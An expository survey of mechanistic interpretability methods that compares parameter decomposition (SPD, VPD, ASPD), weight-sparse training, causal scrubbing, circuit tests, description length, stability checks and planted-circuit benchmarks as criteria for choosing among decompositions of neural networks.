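Activations are the results of a computation that the weights help to carry out. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into components. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a method for this in January 2025, called attribution-based parameter decomposition, with three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights. (This is narrower than the usual meaning of the word, which concerns behaviour.)
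- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little of the network's machinery as possible.

Faithfulness alone leaves an unlimited choice, even for a matrix that just copies two numbers:

```
[1  0]     [1  0]   [0  0]     [½  ½]   [ ½  −½]
[0  1]  =  [0  0] + [0  1]  =  [½  ½] + [−½   ½]
```

In the first pair of components, each component copies one number. In the second, one component handles what the two numbers have in common and the other handles their difference. If the numbers are always either equal or opposite, as with (3, 3) and (2, −2), the second pair is better by the minimality criterion, because only one component has an effect at a time. If one of the numbers is usually zero, the first pair is better. If the input vectors point in all directions, both pairs usually need two components and the criteria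 don't favour either pair. A network's parts therefore depend partly on the data it receives.

In the original method, every component was as large as the whole network, which made the method computationally demanding, and the results were sensitive to settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems. Its method, SPD, builds components from rank-one pieces. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix, responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. A second network is trained to predict how far each piece can be ablated on a given input. SPD tests these predictions by partly ablating random combinations of the pieces predicted to be unnecessary.

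Testing random combinations of components exposes some decompositions that only appear to work. Suppose a weight multiplies its input by 6, and a decomposition splits it into three components that each multiply by 6, plus a leftover that multiplies by −12. These add up to the original weight. If the decomposition treats each of the three as necessary for a different group of inputs, running only the necessary one always gives the right answer. But if one of the other two stays on, the result doubles. Requiring the output to stay correct under every such combination rules out this decomposition.

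Researchers can check these methods on toy models whose correct parts they know. Parameter decomposition has recovered parts that were spread across neurons, heads or layers, and parts that shared dimensions because the network represented more features than it had dimensions. According to a forum post about *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), the method identified the known parts better than its predecessor and avoided shrinking the learned weights. Later work used SPD to find induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, in a transformer trained on a toy version of that task.

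A theoretical toy model also shows where the criteria can fail. It has 64 known circuits in groups of eight, with only one circuit active at a time. The eight circuits in a group can add up to a single rank-one piece, and the penalty for using many pieces at once gives no reason to separate them. To discourage such mergers, Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty in 2026 for pieces that are necessary on many tokens. If n is the number of those tokens, the penalty is proportional to n · log₂(1 + n) for a piece that is always either fully necessary or not at all:

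```
one piece for two jobs:    200 · log₂(201)       ≈ 1,530
a piece for each job:      2 · 100 · log₂(101)   ≈ 1,332
```

Splitting a piece that does two jobs, each on 100 tokens, therefore reduces the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know whether this penalty is the best measure of simplicity, but the choice of measure can determine whether the analyst finds eight parts or 64.

### A whole language model

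The 2026 method, VPD, also replaces some of the random ablations with adversarial ones. It searches for the partial ablation of supposedly unnecessary pieces that changes the output most, and trains the decomposition to keep that change small. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and about 205 were necessary for an average token.

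Some of these pieces span several units of the architecture. In the second attention module, a pair of pieces made several of the six heads attend to the most recent tokens. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, but removing other pieces of the same matrix didn't. Treating each head as a part would have divided this job among several parts.

Running only the necessary pieces increased the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary could do far more damage, producing a KL divergence from the original outputs of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible attack, because an adversary can add up tiny effects that are irrelevant in practice. But they have no principled way to decide how hard the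 adversary should search.

This choice can change the size of a circuit. In one example, the model had to close the angle bracket in "< u, v >". An explanation with only 14 pieces predicted the bracket correctly when everything else was turned off, but failed completely against an adversary. An explanation that had to withstand an adversary was much larger.

The number of pieces in use depends less on the settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number VPD used stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, by a stricter count. Transcoders used nearly all their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split features just because more pieces are available, although its penalties could still affect the total.

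A stable number of pieces doesn't mean that each run finds the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues compared runs with different seeds by finding the most similar counterpart for each piece or feature, then averaging the cosine similarities:

| What they compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Transcoder features, trained to match each layer | 0.81 |
| CLT features, trained to match each layer | 0.61 |
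| Transcoder features, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| CLT features, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole pieces | 0.28 |

The value of 0.28 looks worse than it is, because the similarity of two rank-one pieces is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions. Two pieces that match at 0.7 in both directions score only 0.49. Even when compared separately, though, VPD's directions matched much less well than the features of transcoders trained layer by layer. VPD did slightly better than transcoders that also learned from the final output. The training objective therefore seems to affect consistency at least as much as whether the method splits activations or weights.

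The low similarity also makes the match counts weaker evidence that VPD avoids splitting. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for transcoder features. But a match required a similarity above 0.5, and many VPD pieces may have had no match at all. The steady number of pieces in use is better evidence.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions, but they showed that a piece can be useful without being unique. By changing the writing direction of one piece, they made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. However, they had picked an easy case, and a conventional edit trained on 947 examples worked better.

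### Larger models, one matrix at a time

In a forum post, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers behind VPD described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, give some reason for doubt. They tested VPD and their own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. ASPD learns features and weight components together, and each feature switches one component on or off. The active components have to reproduce their own matrix's output rather than the whole model's.

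To measure interpretability, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four examples on which a component was active and one intruder. For components of Gemma-2-2B, the language model found the intruder 62% of the time with ASPD and 20% of the time, the chance rate, with VPD. VPD's components improved when it was also trained to match the matrix's output, but ASPD still did better. This suggests that a deep model's final output is a poor guide for finding parts far from that output. The experiment doesn't show how VPD would do if it decomposed all of Gemma's matrices together.

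ASPD drops some of the earlier criteria to reach this scale. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's ablation loss because its effects were mixed or negative, but Bushnaq and colleagues credit that loss with preventing feature splitting. Cao and colleagues also chose the number of components and the average number active on each token (32) in advance, as is done with an SAE.

The 67-million-weight model is therefore the largest that these methods have decomposed almost completely, though ASPD has been applied to single matrices in a model with 8 billion weights.

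### Training networks with fewer connections

Researchers can also train a network whose parts are easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, then looked for the smallest circuits that could do various simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on general text. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the network couldn't easily replace it.

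*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that even single weights often have a recognisable role in weight-sparse models, far more often than in ordinary ones. But sparsity reduces capability, and the same paper describes weight-sparse models as retaining only "some language modeling capability". The 16-fold comparison doesn't reflect this loss, because it matches models that predict text about equally well. A sparse model presumably needs some other advantage, such as more neurons, to perform as well as an ordinary one.

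With this approach, the training procedure shapes both the network and its description. The small circuits are parts of the sparse model, but an ordinary model trained on the same text might do the task differently, just as small changes in design produced different patterns in networks that add on a circle. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. The training also required mixtures of sparse and dense layers to predict text well. This ties the sparse model more closely to the dense one, but doesn't prove that they work in the same way.

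## Criteria for preferring one decomposition

An optimiser selects parts that lower its loss, so a low loss can't by itself justify those parts. Similarly, a good fit doesn't justify an algorithm if an analyst adjusted the algorithm until it fitted. The parts and the algorithm both need tests that weren't used to find them.

### Predicting new interventions

An analyst can test a decomposition by using it to predict the result of an intervention before anyone tries it. A weak version of this test repeats a familiar intervention on new inputs. Some of the non-linear alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues trained passed it even on networks with random weights. A decomposition is less likely to pass by accident if the test uses a new kind of intervention. For example, someone who found two variables by swapping one at a time could predict what will happen when they swap both.

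In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), researchers at this AI safety organisation describe how to derive many such predictions mechanically. An explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable, and causal scrubbing interchanges as many as possible in a single run. Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to report whether the first or the second is above 3. An analyst claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their results, and part C doesn't matter. The test then has six steps:

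1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is yes.
2. Work backwards from the output. If only D's result matters, any input with the same result will do, so pick another one, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is above 3, such as (4, 9, 1). For B, pick one that agrees on whether the second number is, such as (7, 2, 5).
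4. Run A with 4 as the first number and random values for the other two, which A supposedly ignores. Run B with 2 as the second number and random values for the others. Run C on a random input.
5. Compute D and the output from this mixture, and compare the output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).
6. Repeat with many random choices and average the loss.

If the analyst is right, the loss should hardly change. If B really checks the third number, step 4 will give it a random one and many answers will be wrong. Redwood reports the share of performance that survives:

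```
            loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing
recovered = ────────────────────────────────────────────────
            loss with shuffled labels − normal loss
```

If the loss is 4.0 with shuffled labels, 1.0 normally and 1.6 after scrubbing, the explanation recovers 80% of the performance.

Redwood tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The explanation was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The explanation scored 88% with added details of how the first two heads get their information, 84% with added details about the third head instead, and 72% with both. The most detailed version combined up to 51 different inputs in one run, so it had many more chances to fail.

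In a two-layer model with induction heads, a simple explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood raised this to 86% by expanding the explanation to include more pathways for information to flow. An analyst who revises an explanation while watching its score is partly fitting it to the test, so the final version needs to be tested on fresh inputs.

A vague explanation can easily pass causal scrubbing. The claim that "the network computes the answer" permits only harmless swaps and recovers all of the network's performance, so scores are comparable only between equally specific explanations. The method also tests only which inputs an explanation treats as equivalent. If every French text in a dataset contains an accent and no other text does, the claim that some part detects French gets the same score as the claim that it detects accents, because both permit the same swaps.

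An explanation can score higher because it leaves out part of the network. A network might use a rule of thumb and have other parts that suppress the rule when it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always applies, those parts are only harmful, so scrubbing them can improve performance enough to hide other gaps in the explanation. Redwood suggests letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever this changes the score most.

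In a retrospective comment, one of the method's developers still considered it the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone has explained. But he doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. The team stopped working on interpretability a few months after these results. Another commenter reported that existing explanations of modular addition did quite well on the test.

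### Complete and minimal circuits

Like one of two redundant XOR circuits, a circuit can work in isolation and still be an incomplete explanation. Suppose parts u and v can each produce the right answer, and the network needs only one of them:

```
removed      full network     circuit containing only u
nothing      right            right
u            right            wrong
```

The circuit containing only u gives the wrong prediction for what happens when someone removes u. Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed tests for such cases in 2022, when they traced how GPT-2 Small chooses the right name in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi:

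```
complete:   for every group of parts K in the circuit,
            score(circuit − K) is close to score(network − K)

minimal:    for every part v in the circuit, there is some group K where
            score(circuit − K − v) is far from score(circuit − K)
```

The group K also matters for minimality. In a circuit with both u and v, removing v alone changes nothing, so a test without K would discard v. But removing v after u breaks the circuit, which shows that v belongs there. A circuit with 20 parts has about a million possible groups, so researchers usually have to test a sample.

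The whole network always passes the completeness test, and the circuit with only u passes the minimality test. Requiring a circuit to pass both tests rules out these two cases, but the result still depends on the choice of units. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that the analyst has to choose the smallest parts to consider. For example, a circuit may need all of its attention heads but still contain many neurons that don't contribute to the task.

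Published circuits don't always meet these standards. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests for preserved behaviour, localisation and minimality to six circuits. A circuit for completing docstrings, the descriptions that programmers attach to functions, passed the minimality test, but removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

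All these scores depend on what replaces a removed part. The table compares three common choices for parts whose two values are equally common:

| Part's value | How the network uses it | Replace with 0 | Replace with the average | Replace with a value from a random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 11 | Checks that it is above 5 | Fails | Works | Works |
| −1 or 1 | Squares it | Fails | Fails | Works |
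| −1 or 1, marking the right answer | Reads it, or uses a backup if it is 0 | Works | Works | Fails half the time |

In the first two rows, the network depends on the part having a normal value, but not on which normal value it has. In the third row, it does depend on which value the part has. Only the random value distinguishes these cases correctly, which is why Redwood Research prefers it. Like any swapped-in value, though, the random value may never occur alongside the others in an ordinary run.

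The choice of replacement values also matters in real models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report seven searches for a name-choosing circuit in a version of Llama with about a billion weights. Two of the searches found the same six-connection circuit, but it disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs in one search and 82% in the other, probably because the searches used different replacement values.

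### Why the best circuit is hard to find

A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, too many to test one by one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer search could avoid testing them all. They studied multi-layer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a separate part.

Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces a network's output for a single input is NP-hard. This means no known method can solve every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists think none exists. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit can be larger than the smallest one by up to a fixed number of neurons.

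Finding a circuit that works for every possible input is probably even harder. Running a proposed circuit is enough to check it on one input, but checking it on all inputs may be infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail on other inputs.

Necessary circuits are also hard to find. A necessary circuit includes at least one neuron from every circuit that can produce the behaviour, so removing it breaks the behaviour even if the network has backup circuits. It would be valuable for controlling the network, and its neurons would be good candidates for a key subtask.

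Adolfi and colleagues call a working circuit quasi-minimal if it has at least one neuron it can't do without, even if others are superfluous. This is a weaker requirement than minimality, and such a circuit can be found efficiently by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. For example, if two neurons always add 5 and −5 to the output, removing either one changes the result but removing both doesn't, so this search keeps both. A popular automated method from 2023 works roughly this way, which may be why it finds useful circuits that contain unnecessary parts.

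These results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence is against it. For a single input, researchers can also translate the search into a logic problem for which good practical solvers exist. No one yet knows whether an efficient method could find a minimal circuit of unrestricted size. For now, a failed search for a smaller circuit is weak evidence that none exists.

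### Counting bits

Minimality penalises extra parts but doesn't determine how much accuracy a part must add to justify including it. Description length measures complexity and error in the same unit, by adding the number of bits needed to write down an account of the network to the number needed to correct the account's errors.

Suppose a network gives yes-or-no answers to n questions and an account predicts a share e of them wrongly. The approximate cost of listing the errors is:

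```
n · [ e · log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) · log₂(1/(1 − e)) ]
```

If each part of an account takes 150 bits to describe, two accounts of 1,000 answers might compare as follows:

| Account | Bits for the account | Wrong predictions | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts | 300 | 100 | 469 | 769 |
| Three parts | 450 | 50 | 286 | 736 |

The third part takes 150 bits to specify and saves 183, so it is worth including. With only 200 answers and the same error rates, it would save 37 bits, and the two-part account would be preferable. The preference changes at about 820 answers, although the network is the same.

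The result also depends on the language in which the accounts are written. If each part took 200 bits to describe, the two-part account would be shorter with 1,000 answers, at 869 bits compared with 886. A theorem limits this effect, since one can always add a program that translates between two general-purpose languages. But such a program may take thousands of bits, far more than the 33 that separate the accounts in the table.

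Description length does help with the coloured shapes from the discussion of sparse autoencoders. The sparsity penalty favours nine features for combinations such as "blue square" over six features for the three colours and three shapes. If all nine combinations are equally common, naming one takes log₂ 9 bits with either dictionary, because log₂ 3 bits for the colour plus log₂ 3 bits for the shape equals log₂ 9. Description length therefore favours the six-feature dictionary, which is shorter to describe. If only three of the combinations ever occurred, it would favour a dictionary of those three. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), which *Evaluating Explanations* cites, applies description length to sparse autoencoders.

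Description length can favour a bad account because it is short. If a network outputs "yes" for 990 questions out of 1,000, the account "it always outputs yes" needs only about 81 bits to correct its errors, but it leaves out whatever distinguishes the other ten. Description length can also favour the wrong algorithm. Program 1 needs fewer operations than Program 2 to compute (a + b) · c, so it gives a shorter account of the outputs even if the network runs Program 2. To avoid this, the analyst must also count wrong predictions about swaps as errors. The compact-proofs approach also favours short explanations, but its measure of success is the accuracy a proof can guarantee.

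### Stability under new data and settings

If a circuit belongs to the network, an analyst should find much the same circuit with another sample of similar inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested this for three language tasks by resampling each dataset 100 times and searching for a circuit each time. They measured overlap as Lee and colleagues did for pruned components, but counted connections instead of units. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have 26 distinct connections in total, so their overlap is 14/26, or 0.54.

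The paper first measured the effect of each connection on single inputs in GPT-2 Small. Even when the effects were calculated exactly, their standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. Exact calculation takes two runs for every connection and input, so most searches estimate the effects from gradients. With these estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. A search that keeps the strongest connections can therefore keep different ones after a small change in the data.

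The following averages cover several models and tasks:

| Change to the data | Average overlap | Disagreement with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generating a new dataset | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. The averages aren't fully comparable, though, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for the subject-verb agreement task. The circuits also often matched the model poorly. A circuit whose output differs from the model's on 44% of inputs would be a bad explanation even if every search found it.

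A task in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt gives stronger evidence. In the billion-weight Llama model, six of the seven combinations of search settings produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of inputs. One of these circuits had 28 connections and another had 10, but they shared only three of their 35 distinct connections (an overlap of 0.086), so comparing error rates could not show which circuit to prefer.

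Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8, which for two circuits of 20 connections each means sharing about 18. They also recommend varying the strength of the intervention, because adding more noise to the inputs changed which connections seemed important.

Instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally right, since better estimates might reduce it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces some causes of the variance and claims to reduce it where that is desirable. Some variation is real, because a network can handle different inputs differently. In *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, for example, a sparse-autoencoder feature seemed important for choosing names in general but was involved only when the sentence named the giver first. Averaging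 over both kinds of sentence would give a stable but misleading estimate of the feature's role.

As with sparse autoencoders, a search can also return the same wrong answer every time, perhaps because its settings always favour the last layer. A search that keeps only one of two backups, like u and v, may alternate between them even though the network never changes. Reporting both backups solves this problem.

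### Networks with a planted answer

Researchers can check a decomposition method more directly by using a network whose parts they already know. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer knows which variables the transformer computes and where it stores them. If the compiled circuit has 10 connections and a method returns 12, of which 8 are correct, the method has found 80% of the circuit, and 67% of the connections it returned are correct.

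Compiled weights keep each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and a method might succeed only because of this unusual tidiness. InterpBench (2024) therefore uses transformers trained by gradient descent to follow a known algorithm. Training penalises the network if swapping activations inside the planted circuit has the wrong effect, or if swapping them outside it changes the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, and the algorithm is still known.

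Testing a method on networks with planted answers can show whether it invents structure or misses it. The main limitation is that this evaluates the method rather than any particular result. Success on planted networks supports a decomposition of a language model only if the language model is similar in the ways that matter, and researchers usually don't know whether it is. A designer can also tune a method to a benchmark. Even the training used for InterpBench guarantees that a network follows the planted algorithm only under the kinds of swap that training covered, so the network could have extra mechanisms that other interventions would reveal.

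In ordinary models, researchers have to judge methods by the effects of interventions instead. *MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate a task's mechanism or a specific concept in a network. It is meant to replace the ad hoc comparisons that researchers often use to present new methods. *MIB* describes any benchmark as a claim about what a field should consider important, so a high score is most useful to someone who accepts that claim.

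### Editing and prediction

One decomposition might be preferable to another because it helps people do something they couldn't do before. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A label with the word "phone" stuck on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted this. Researchers then found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

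Such a prediction is good evidence because it concerns inputs unlike those in the usual tests. But making it doesn't require a complete or unique decomposition. Knowing that some neurons respond to both words and pictures is enough to expect the mistake, whatever the rest of the network does.

Success at editing is weaker evidence about how a network works. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layers where causal tests seemed to locate a fact poorly predicted the layers where editing the weights changed that fact most successfully. A later layer can overwrite what an earlier one added to the residual stream, which may explain this result. An edit can therefore work in a place that the network doesn't normally use for the fact. The dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described is a smaller-scale example of the same effect.

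A fair test of usefulness also compares a method with an alternative. The emoticon edit that Bushnaq and colleagues made, for example, worked less well than conventional training. A retrospective on causal scrubbing recommends judging methods by practical tasks, such as detecting when someone has tampered with a measurement. Such tasks give clear scores, but a method can do well on the chosen task and still be wrong about the rest of the network.

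### What belongs to a mechanism

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a criterion for what counts as a component of a mechanism. A component must be a physical part of the whole, and changing what either one does must be able to change what the other does. For instance, damaging the hippocampus impairs people's memory for new events, and giving people something to remember changes activity in the hippocampus.

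The second direction excludes background conditions. Stopping someone's heart would stop them remembering anything, but asking them to remember a list of words has little effect on their heartbeat. Similarly, a unit in a neural network that always outputs 10 may be essential to a task without taking part in it. Replacing its output with zero makes the network fail at the task, but changing the network's input never affects the unit.

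Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016) objected to the idea of intervening on the whole. An ideal intervention changes one thing directly and affects others only through it. But the activity of a whole consists of the activities of its parts, so nobody can change the whole without directly changing some of its parts. In a memory experiment, the researcher actually changes the words a person sees, and these cause the hippocampus to respond.

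The best reply is to drop the idea of causation between a whole and its parts. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich argued in 2021 that the experiments show which things lie causally between a mechanism's input and output. This account suits neural networks well because researchers can change the input and watch a part respond, then change the part and watch the output.

The criterion also admits most neurons in a densely connected network, because most of them respond to the input and have some effect on the output. The analyst therefore needs a threshold to exclude any of them. A backup part such as v may fail the criterion, because changing it alone has no effect. And the criterion doesn't determine how to group the neurons that meet it.

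### One true decomposition or many

Plato compared good classification to cutting an animal at its joints. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the image, and it is reasonable to hope that networks have joints too. A network has a definite causal structure, whatever anyone wants to know about it. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to follow known formulas, so there was a right answer about which formula each one followed. Some boundaries, like those of Simon's molecules, also don't depend on the observer's choices.

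Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. They point out that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is more real. On this view, it isn't necessarily a problem when a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several, though it looks like one to people who assume there is a correct level of detail.

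Even a definite causal structure doesn't determine how coarsely a system should be described, which is a strong objection to the hope of finding natural divisions in it. Informational closure is one attempt to identify levels without referring to anyone's purpose, but several levels of the same system can be informationally closed.

Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, and would judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention in different research contexts. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need to divide the model differently from someone who wants to detect deception. They add that behaviour should inform the search for mechanisms, since unusual errors and patterns of failure can indicate which algorithm a system uses. Rounding errors distinguished Programs 1 and 2 in this way.

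The best case for pluralism is nested mechanisms, such as a nerve cell and its ion channels, because their descriptions are compatible. Programs 1 and 2, by contrast, are equally detailed but predict different outputs after a swap, so at most one of them describes what a given network does. Most explanations of the small XOR network also conflict with each other. The purpose of an explanation can determine how much detail it needs, but it can't make a false prediction about an intervention true.

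A pluralist can accept this, since a decomposition that wrongly predicts the effects of interventions is a poor guide to understanding or control. The remaining disagreement is about purposes that nobody can specify in advance. Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole, because people will use it in untested situations. If so, a set of decompositions that each suit a known purpose may not be enough. A pluralist can answer that anyone giving a general account would still have to choose a level of detail, and that researchers can judge the account only by the predictions they manage to test.

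### What each criterion can separate

The most familiar conflict is between accounts like Programs 1 and 2, which predict the same ordinary outputs but different effects from a single swap. Accounts can also agree about single interventions but disagree about behaviour. For example, two accounts might both predict that removing a part lowers a score by 5, but predict different scores for the intact system.

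Two accounts can agree about the effect of removing each component alone but disagree about removing them together. One analyst might claim that components u and v back each other up, while another claims that neither has anything to do with the task. Both correctly predict that removing u or v alone changes nothing, but only the first predicts that removing both will affect performance.

| Criterion | Same behaviour, different single interventions | Same single interventions, different behaviour | Same behaviour and single interventions |
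|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing ordinary outputs | No | Yes | No |
| Changing one part at a time | Yes | No | No |
| Causal scrubbing | Yes, if the accounts permit different swaps | Only if they permit different swaps | Yes, if they permit different swaps |
| Completeness and minimality | If they name different parts | Yes, before removing anything | Yes, by removing several parts |
| Description length | If wrong predictions about swaps count as errors | Yes, through the cost of errors | Prefers the shorter account, even if it is wrong |
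| Stability | Prefers the account that recurs, even if it is wrong | The same | The same |
| Planted structure | Tests the method that found the accounts, not the accounts | The same | The same |
| Editing and prediction | If the edit uses an intervention they disagree about | Yes, by prediction | If the edit changes several parts |
| Mutual manipulability | If they disagree about which parts respond and have an effect | No | No |
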